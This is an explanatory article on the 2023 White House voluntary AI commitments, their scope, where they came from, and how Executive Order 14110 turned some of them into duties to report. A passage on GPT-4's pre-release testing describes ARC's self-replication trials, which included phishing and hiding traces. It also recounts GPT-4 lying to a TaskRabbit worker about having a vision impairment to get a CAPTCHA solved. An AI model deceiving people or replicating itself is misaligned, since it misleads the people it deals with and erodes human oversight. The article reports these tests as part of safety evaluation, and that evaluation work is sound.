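# The White House Voluntary AI Commitments of July 2023: From Company Practice to Government Policy, and How Far They Were Kept

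## What the companies promised in July 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight written promises about the development of artificial intelligence that leading companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. The first seven signatories, on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The promises are grouped under safety, security and trust, and most concern generative models, which produce text, images, sound or computer code. No statute required companies to make these promises or to keep them.

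At the announcement, Biden called the promises "real" and "concrete". He also said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The commitments exist in two versions. The July companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The September companies agreed to its *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which has much the same wording but a different rule for which models are covered and several new qualifications. It is unclear which version Apple accepted, because the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records only that Apple signed on.

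### Eight promises under three headings

The first safety promise is to red-team new models. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harm or reveal dangerous abilities: a tester might play a customer with a grudge and try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. The companies undertook to do this with their own staff and with independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

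- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a model makes it easier to design or acquire a weapon
- cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including any capacity to control physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- harms to society, such as bias and discrimination

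The promise does not mention nuclear weapons by name, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study that scored all sixteen signatories, includes them in its summary. Testers were to cover the five items, but the companies set no score that a model had to reach on any of them. Under the cyber item, a hacking skill might be appropriate to leave in a model, since defenders can use it too.

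The other safety promise is to share information about risks, dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. A company keeps it mainly by founding or joining a forum that develops common safety standards. The wording is loose, since the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new threats but companies don't have to share anything in particular. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

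Under security, the companies promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Each company agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment, and set up an insider threat programme to detect and stop misuse of access by its own staff or contractors. The programme has to be consistent with the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded all its secrets badly could meet the standard with a poor programme.

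The weight promise also covers only unreleased weights. Meta already let the public download some of its most advanced models, and the promise no longer applied to a model once Meta had published its weights. The fact sheet the White House issued that day, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), adds that companies should release weights only on purpose and after considering the security risks. Ee and O'Brien objected that the announcement didn't explain how a company should make that decision, on which the seven differed sharply.

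The companies also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. The usual method is a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, but a contest or prize would also count. Alternatively, a company could add its AI systems to a bounty programme it already runs. The new schemes were meant to cover "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", but an older programme may pay only for conventional security holes. A company could therefore arguably keep the promise without ever paying someone who had tricked its chatbot into giving dangerous advice. No company promised a safe harbour, an assurance that it would not sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith.

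The first promise under trust was to mark AI-made audio and images. Companies could use a watermark, provenance data, or both. A watermark is a signal built into generated content that software can detect. Provenance data is a signed record attached to a file that shows how someone made it and with what tool. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies also promised to build tools that check whether content came from their own system. They exempted material that people can readily tell from reality, and material designed to be recognisably artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

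The marking promise does not cover text. The fact sheet refers to AI-generated "content" in general, so someone who read only that would expect marks on AI-written articles too. Ee and O'Brien noticed the gap within weeks. They knew of technical barriers to watermarking text but could not tell whether those barriers explained the omission. The promise also applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. The companies gave no date for developing one, so a company that takes longer to do so postpones its own obligation.

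The remaining three promises also come under trust. The companies agreed to publish a report, usually called a system card or model card, with every significant new public model within scope. It should cover the model's abilities and limits, its proper and improper uses, the safety evaluations, and the results of adversarial testing, though companies could withhold findings on dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to publish. They agreed to prioritize research on harms to society, and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. They also agreed to support work on frontier models (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) that could help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and to support training for students and workers.

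### Which models count

A one-sentence scope clause near the top of the document limits the promises that mention particular models. Five of the eight do, covering red-teaming, weight protection, bounties, marking and public reporting. The clause does not limit the promises on sharing information, researching social harms and addressing society's great problems.

In July the clause restricted the five promises to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The five promises therefore applied to no product available on the day of the announcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) told clients that the promises would bind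 only the next generation of models.

Senator Mark Warner thought this scope too narrow. In letters of 16 August 2023, Warner (2023) told the seven chief executives that less capable models were also open to misuse, and could be misused most often because more people used them. He urged the companies to extend every promise to those models. On the same day he wrote to several firms outside the group, asking whether they would join. Scale AI and Stability AI joined within a month and Apple almost a year later. Midjourney and Databricks, which also received letters, are not among the sixteen signatories.

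The September clause no longer uses the industry frontier or a list of named models as its threshold. It covers any model that surpasses "the current most advanced model" of the company making the promise.

The effect of the change can be seen in Inflection-2, a model that Inflection AI, a July signatory, announced on 22 November 2023. *Inflection-2* (2023) presented the newly trained model as the second most capable language model in the world. In the company's own tests, it beat PaLM 2 on most standard benchmarks and came behind GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge. The company also called it "substantially more capable" than its predecessor, Inflection-1. The July clause does not cover Inflection-2, because GPT-4 was still ahead of it, but the September clause does, because it outperformed Inflection's previous best model.

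Inflection joined in July, and the White House's September fact sheet attributes the second round of commitments only to the eight new companies. Under the July wording, therefore, none of the five model-specific promises applied to Inflection-2, although the company's announcement of the model cited the commitments in its paragraph on safety. Inflection AI's earlier statement, *The precautionary principle* (2023), was ambiguous about how much the company had agreed to. It described the agreement as being about "the very largest AI models" but, a few paragraphs later, summarized the first promise as "Challenge and red-team everything."

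The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If it means current on 21 July 2023, the threshold is fixed at the level of GPT-4 and the other named models, and the promises permanently cover every later model that exceeds it. If it means current at the time of each release, the threshold rises with every advance, and the promises cover only a model more powerful than everything else on the market. The named models favour a fixed threshold, since they provide a definite basis for comparison. But they follow an "e.g.", as examples of a frontier, which moves as models improve. The September clause has the same ambiguity, but it matters less there because a company usually intends its next flagship model to outperform its last one.

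| Case | July clause, fixed bar | July clause, moving bar | September clause, fixed bar | September clause, moving bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2: behind GPT-4, ahead of the company's previous best | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| A later flagship that beats every model named in July and the company's previous best, but trails a rival's newer model | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
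| A later budget model that beats every model named in July and the company's 2023 best, but not its current flagship | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside |

The fixed reading of the July text seems better. On the moving reading, a company could escape the five promises by releasing its model a week after a stronger rival, which is hard to reconcile with the preface, which gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. But the wording does not rule out the moving reading, and a company accused of breaking a promise could rely on it if a rival's model was stronger. Neither version defines "overall more powerful" or sets a benchmark or computing power threshold for it, so it is unclear whether the promises cover a model that leads in mathematics but lags in coding.

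### What else changed in September

Nearly all the other September changes loosen the text. A new sentence in the introduction says that companies' responsibilities depend on their part in building and supplying AI, and that how a company ranks and manages risks depends on what each system can do. This suited the newcomers, several of which mainly build on or supply other firms' models. Developers now need to address the five red-teaming subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which leaves them to judge relevance. A phrase about consistency with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" now appears in both safety promises.

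The reference to contracts could matter most, because a company writes its own contracts and might agree with a customer or supplier to keep certain findings private. But in the red-teaming promise, the phrase appears where companies state their belief that red-teaming is essential, not where they commit to doing it, so it is debatable how much it limits the testing itself. The six promises from weight protection onwards are identical in both versions.

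### How long, and with what force

In both versions, the companies say they "intend" the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause sets no end date and does not specify whose regulations count (federal, state or foreign) or how much overlap makes the issues substantially the same. Whether any later rule has met the condition is a question for the period after January 2025.

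The companies set no deadlines. Biden said they would implement the promises immediately, but a promise to "develop" a marking system or "establish" a bounty has no natural due date. The commitments also include no rule on what a company must do after a bad test result. A company could find in red-teaming that its model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, describe its procedures in a report, release the model anyway, and still have kept the red-teaming promise as written. Ee and O'Brien raised a milder version of this point, asking whether senior managers would have to see the results before deciding on a release, and whether outside experts would test the final model or only an earlier version.

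The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies' public promises or to report progress to the public, which Wang and colleagues call a central design flaw. The text also sets no penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine identified the Federal Trade Commission as a possible enforcer, since it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has in the past treated a company's broken public promises as deception.

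Any such case would first have to show that a company had broken a promise, and the wording of the promises makes that difficult. Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into thirty yes-or-no questions and had two people independently score every signatory. The two agreed on 363 of 480 answers, about three-quarters, and ambiguity in the promises was a main cause of the disagreements. The researchers also point out that only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish information about what they had done. A signatory could therefore have an excellent insider threat programme and never mention it without breaking any of the promises.

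## Where the wording came from

Few of the ideas in the July 2023 text were new. Several companies already brought in outsiders to test their models, one had recently opened a bug bounty, and researchers had proposed much of the rest. Some critics dismissed the commitments the day they were announced as a description of what the companies were already doing.

### The GPT-4 tests

The clearest precedent for the red-teaming promise is the testing OpenAI did before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe early versions of the model. It eventually recruited more than fifty, in fields from biological and nuclear risk to law and healthcare.

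The system card covers all five subjects in the July promise. On weapons, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes cut several hours from the research without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They also examined nuclear weapons. On cyber abilities, security experts found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks to exploit them. The other three subjects are bias, the model's interactions with other systems, and self-replication.

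Self-replication is the most distinctive item the two documents share. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The trial tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding traces of activity. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

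In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person during a task, but weak evidence that it could have planned the scheme alone.

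ARC could not train the model further for these tasks, and never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both further training and the released version, but the July promise requires neither. Ee and O'Brien asked whether outside experts would get to test the final model, which ARC had not been able to do with GPT-4.

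The close match between the lists suggests that the drafters worked from the system card or from people who knew it, though no public document confirms this. OpenAI had called the replication risk "speculative". In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the clause did not reflect "grounded thinking about actual risks". Bender suspected that Nvidia and IBM were missing from the July group partly because they took such fears less seriously. Both companies signed in September, but by then the text asked developers to address self-replication only where it was relevant to their models.

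### Weights, bounties and watermarks

For the other promises, the best record of what people were proposing is a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed with fifty statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about half from people at the laboratories. The researchers also noted which practices the laboratories had publicly adopted.

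Outside red-teaming was among the most popular proposals, with 98% of respondents agreeing with it. The researchers described red-teaming as already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bug bounties also had broad support. OpenAI had recently announced one, but the researchers found nothing similar at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The survey's proposal was to pay people for reporting dangerous capabilities as well as security holes, which the July text arguably left optional.

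The survey proposed tracking every copy of a powerful model's weights, guarding against industrial and state espionage, and eventually matching or exceeding the security of intelligence agencies. In July the companies promised to protect weights as they protect trade secrets, which is a much lower standard.

It is harder to establish how well the companies already guarded their weights. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued that they had an obvious financial motive to do so, since training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars. His comment appears in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), CNAS's annotated copy of the White House fact sheet. But officials had their own reasons to want this promise. Ee and O'Brien note that the head of the National Security Agency,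 Paul Nakasone, and the US cyberspace ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

None of the survey's fifty statements concerns watermarks or provenance data. The July text describes watermarking as work still to be done, so of all the promises, the watermarking one least resembles a description of what companies were already doing.

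### From May to July 2023

On a call with reporters on the evening of 3 May, an unnamed senior official announced that major AI companies would submit their models to public testing that August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention (White House 2023, call transcript). The companies included Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CFO Dive, a business news site.

Thousands of people were to test the models against two documents the administration had already issued, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The companies would learn of any problems so they could fix them. The official said red-teaming had worked well in cybersecurity and the government was now adapting it to language models. When a reporter asked whether the testing would continue as products changed, the official called the event "an important first step" and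 promised nothing further. The July text keeps red-teaming but replaces public participation with a requirement for independent experts, whom the companies choose.

The next day Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) readout lists nine other officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, science adviser Arati Prabhakar, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy Bruce Reed. President Biden joined briefly. The group discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and protection against attack, which roughly match the July headings of trust, safety and security. In the readout, the executives agreed only to keep engaging with the administration.

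Amazon, Inflection and Meta, which all signed in July, were not at the meeting. Fortune (2023) noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not on the guest list. It is unclear when the three companies joined the talks.

According to the fact sheet that CNAS reproduced, the White House then hosted a second meeting at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. Ee and O'Brien report that White House adviser Anne Neuberger also said the government had briefed leading laboratories on cybersecurity. The briefing and the meeting may have been the same event.

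By 9 June a text was in progress. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported an interview in which Zients said that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". The administration had chosen voluntary commitments partly because it feared that regulation would move too slowly. Global Relay, a trade publication, describes the commitments as the result of exchanges between the companies, Biden and Harris after the May meeting. The White House also consulted twenty other governments.

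The published accounts include no drafts, so they do not show who proposed or deleted any of the wording. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who worked at the US AI Safety Institute, later described the 2023 negotiations as being about voluntary access to new models before release, so that they could be tested for national security risks. The July text does not commit the companies to giving the government such access. Either the idea was dropped during the talks, or Reich was including a later arrangement in his account of them.

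The link to the GovAI survey is equally uncertain. One named respondent, Tantum Collins, had worked on AI in the White House's science office (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*), but this overlap doesn't show that anyone used the survey in drafting the commitments.

Each company sent a senior executive to the announcement on 21 July. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists them as Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business, Amodei, Kent Walker of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Nick Clegg of Meta, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Only Amodei had also attended the meeting on 4 May.

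### A common minimum, or existing practice written down?

In these talks, officials may have taken good practice from the more careful companies and made it a minimum for all seven. Schuett and colleagues had sketched a path of this kind, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators finally write them into law. Alternatively, the companies may have written down what they already did and kept out anything that would have burdened them. The survey allows a rough test of these two readings because it shows what informed people were proposing before the text was finished. Respondents scored each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

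| Proposed practice | Mean score | In the July 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teaming before release | 1.8 | Yes, for major public releases within scope |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 1.8 | No, though independent experts take part in red-teaming |
| Pausing development if a model proves sufficiently dangerous | 1.6 | No |
| Protection against espionage | 1.6 | In part, for unreleased weights |
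| Bug bounties | 1.5 | Yes, or a contest, prize or existing scheme |
| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 1.4 | No |
| No open release of powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.3 | No |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 1.1 | No |
| Notifying a government before release | 0.9 | No |

The commitments include bounties but leave out audits and pausing, which experts rated higher, so popularity among experts does not explain which practices were included. The commitments leave each company to decide whether to train or release a model. Under most of the omitted practices, an outsider or a bad test result could have constrained that decision.

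Pausing is the most telling omission, because even company staff, answering anonymously as individuals, leaned clearly towards a practice that their employers did not promise. Respondents from the laboratories gave it 1.4, against 1.9 from everyone else, a difference too small in this sample to be statistically significant. The survey left open how dangerous a model would have to be to warrant a pause, and a company might reasonably refuse to sign until someone had settled that.

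The commitments did not address releasing weights for a more innocent reason. The experts were less united on it, with 13.7% disagreeing, and so were the companies, so a text that all seven could sign was unlikely to settle the matter. The gap was still serious. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the fact sheet's line on releasing weights "a gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and a version of one of its models without the safeguards appeared online within a day.

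The first reading better fits the text of the commitments. Seven companies promised bounties, which one laboratory had already offered, and tests for self-replication, which OpenAI had already commissioned for a single model. They also promised to build a way of marking AI-generated content. Fist thought the agreement was meaningful because the seven included most of the companies able to build frontier systems.

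Officials seem to have got the companies to agree to a common minimum, made up of measures that experts broadly supported and that left the companies in control of their releases. The record doesn't show whether the companies fought to keep out the other measures experts supported or officials never asked for them.

The companies' own statements fit either reading. OpenAI described a process "coordinated by the White House" that would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. But it also said it would "continue" to refine its governance practices and "continue" to invest in research, which suggests little change in its plans. Clegg called the commitments an important first step and a model for other governments, and Smith called them a foundation for keeping AI's promise ahead of its risks. Both statements appear in a New York Times report that the Honolulu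 Star-Advertiser reprinted as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*.

The same report cited experts who said that the companies' practices already reflected the promises. It judged the agreed rules to be largely "the lowest common denominator", which every company could interpret differently, and observed that companies would want to protect their model weights anyway, as intellectual property. Its next example was Microsoft, which had spent the previous week responding to a hack in which China had apparently obtained one of its most closely guarded keys. A company can fail to protect a secret even when it has strong reasons to, so a promise to do better need not be empty just because it matches the company's interests.

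Seamans, writing for New York University's business school, agreed that companies were probably keeping some of the promises already. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further and told the Daily Caller News Foundation that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". Because of the scope clause, that was largely true of products already on sale. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that companies wanted to help write the standards by which others would judge them. Nonnecke also pointed to recent cuts in trust and safety teams, which the companies had just promised to empower.

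Other critics focused on what the commitments left out. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who had testified before Congress, thought the biggest omission was a requirement to disclose training data, according to Global Relay. One respondent to the GovAI survey had suggested the same kind of openness. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called for enforceable rules from Congress and regulators.

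The administration did not dispute that last point. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said the government needed legislation to give it the authority to hold companies accountable. The disagreement was over whether a voluntary text would advance that legislation or, as Bender feared, let the government appear to act while it compromised with the companies it ought to regulate.

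Fist's more modest proposal at CNAS was to give companies a way to prove that they had met a particular promise, especially on security, where compliance on paper may fall well short of what is needed. Without such proof, outsiders could check the claim that companies "already did this" no better than they could check the promises. Wang and colleagues later scored the sixteen signatories on their public record of protecting model weights, and eleven received zero. A zero means that public evidence was missing, so those companies may still have protected their weights.

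## Executive Order 14110: which promises became legal duties

On 30 October 2023, three months after the July announcement, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An unnamed official quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* had said the administration was developing executive action "where you'll see more of a government role". The White House had also called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in its fact sheet on the second group of signatories, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When the order came out, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that it "codifies"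 the July commitments.

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their model weights and what their red-team tests had found. It placed no requirements on private developers for marking AI-made content or rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and it did not require any company to pass a test.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where the law already gives the president power over them, so most of Executive Order 14110's 36 pages consist of tasks for government agencies, such as speeding up visas for AI specialists and planning how to regulate AI in drug development. AGORA's catalogue entry for the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classifies it as applying mainly to government.

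### What developers had to report

Section 4.2, which contains the duties on developers, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), that is useful in many contexts and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these risks still meets the definition. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent counts if it would explain this once its refusals were removed.

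Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

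The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The July red-teaming promise lists nearly the same subjects in the same sequence, but it also includes chemical and radiological risks and ends with harms to society such as bias.

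The interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted". A developer could therefore train a very large model, skip the biological tests, tell Commerce it had no results, and still comply with the order. If the model fell within the July scope clause, releasing it would break the promise to give biological risks significant attention. Once NIST had written its guidelines, companies were to report how their models performed in "relevant" tests based on them. This seems to assume that developers would run the tests, but section 4.2 does not explicitly require them to.

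The section also did not set a passing score, require a company to delay a release after a bad result, or let Commerce block one. The July promises lacked these provisions too. Government testing of models before release remained voluntary. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview transcript, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, said there was "no binding anything" from the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute early access to their models by agreement.

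The order likewise required companies to describe how they protected model weights but set no minimum standard for those protections, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it honestly. The order went further than the July promise in one respect, because the reporting duty covered the weights of any dual-use foundation model, not only unreleased ones.

Even so, the reporting duty, unlike the commitments, gave the government a way to find out what a company was doing, including its plans for models it had not yet trained. The public gained much less, because the reports under section 4.2 went to Commerce, which had to keep them confidential. In July, companies had promised to publish safety reports on significant new releases.

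### Marking, open weights and outside reports

Section 4.5 of the order assigned all the work on labelling AI-made content to government, although Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, listed "synthetic content labeling" among the requirements for developers. Commerce had 240 days to report on existing methods of labelling such content, detecting it and tracing its origin, and then 180 days to turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office had a further 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have fallen in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

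The order's definitions of synthetic content and watermarking both include text, which the July promise to mark AI-generated content leaves out. But section 4.5 placed no duty on developers, so the wider definitions did not require OpenAI or Google to mark AI-generated text.

Section 4.6 addressed openly released weights, which the July text had not covered. It said that publishing weights could greatly benefit innovation but also let people remove a model's safeguards. The order did not restrict publication, so Meta could keep publishing its models' weights while the Commerce Department studied the matter. The department had 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations, which could include voluntary measures, regulation or international agreements.

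The order gave outsiders who find flaws in AI systems no right to a reward, no channel for reports and no safe harbour. Even its closest provisions did not require private developers to consider reports from researchers who had bypassed a chatbot's safeguards. The budget office was to recommend how agencies should arrange external testing of the AI they used. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were to try using AI to find flaws in government software. In healthcare, a new programme was to collect reports of clinical errors caused by AI, working with patient safety organizations that took part voluntarily.

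| July 2023 promise | Duty on private developers under the order | Related task for government |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team major new models | Report the results of tests on models above the threshold | Write guidelines for red-teaming |
| Protect unreleased weights | Report who holds the weights and how they are protected | Consult the public on openly released weights |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None | Recommend external testing for AI that agencies use |
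| Mark AI-made audio and images | None | Study marking methods, issue guidance, label official content |

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

It would be hard to tell from the definition alone whether a half-trained model was a dual-use foundation model, because nobody yet knows what it can do. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one addition or multiplication).

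A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when training works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. Commerce later proposed counting a paired multiplication and addition as two operations, as this estimate does. Counting each pair as one would halve a model's total and could take it below the threshold.

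Take a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵

This is just under 10²⁶, so the reporting duty would not apply to the model. Training on another trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the duty would then apply. A smaller model would need far more text to reach the threshold, about 238 trillion tokens if it had 70 billion parameters.

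The temporary threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in one data centre linked by very fast networking. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

The July scope clause depends on comparing finished models, while a company can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The order's test therefore avoided the July clause's disputes over wording, but it measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do.

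A model can meet one test but not the other. If a company found a more efficient training method and used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model that outperformed GPT-4 and every other model then available, the July promises would apply but the order would not require a report. A company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that trailed GPT-4 and never went on sale would have to report to Commerce, even though the July promises would not apply.

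CNAS (2023) had pointed out that the July clause also seemed to leave out specialized systems, which lack GPT-4's breadth. The order partly filled that gap by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Such a model might help someone alter a virus even if it can't do general tasks like writing an email.

In September 2024, almost a year after the order, Commerce estimated that the general threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. Like the July promises, the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

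### How far the commitments were the template

The best evidence that the drafters worked from the commitments is the order's list of interim red-team tests. It contains an unusual combination of biological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication, in the same sequence as the July text. Both documents also include weight protection. Officials intended to build on the July promises, which the White House had described as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Some of the same people were also involved, including Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had attended the May 2023 meeting with chief executives and later convened the council that oversaw the order's implementation.

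The drafters of section 4.2 more likely took the list directly from the July text than from an earlier source, because the two White House documents give the subjects in the same order and were published close together. An earlier source is still possible, since OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had covered the same subjects in March.

Much of the rest of the order came from sources other than the July commitments. It required minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and attributed several of them to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both older than the commitments. The part on foreign customers of American cloud companies built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on 19 January 2021. The order also covered at length the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, which the commitments do not mention. Its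 eight guiding principles do not correspond to the eight commitments, and include civil rights, support for workers and the government's own use of AI.

The order mentions the companies' voluntary commitments in its section on foreign policy, where it directs the State Department to encourage allies to support similar ones. This fits Buchanan's account, in which he described the order as taking much of the vision in the Blueprint and "making it more concrete", whereas he called the G7 code of conduct, issued the same day, "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments".

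The commitments were therefore probably the template for the red-teaming part of section 4.2, and perhaps for its part on model weights, but not for the order as a whole. Even in section 4.2, officials kept the subjects of the promises but required companies to report on them instead of taking the promised actions.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden required those reports under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its best-known powers, in Title I, let a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Section 4.2 used a milder power in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate for administering the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated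 this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey companies.

In a Federal Register notice (2024), Commerce explained why the power to study defence industries should extend to a chatbot's safety tests. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and they would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models and whether they would be available for defence. It also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for work where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it had to prepare for adversaries using similar models to develop weapons. On this reasoning, red-team results help the government judge both the quality of a defence supply and a threat that defence firms may have to counter.

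The fullest objection is in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), by Ashley Mehra of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Mehra argued that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies of essential goods, and that presidents had mostly used it for tangible needs such as minerals, an oil pipeline and ventilators. AI was not in short supply. The act allows the government to gather only the information needed to administer it, and Mehra thought the order used this power to prepare for future regulation. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read sweeping economic or political powers into a statute unless Congress clearly granted them.

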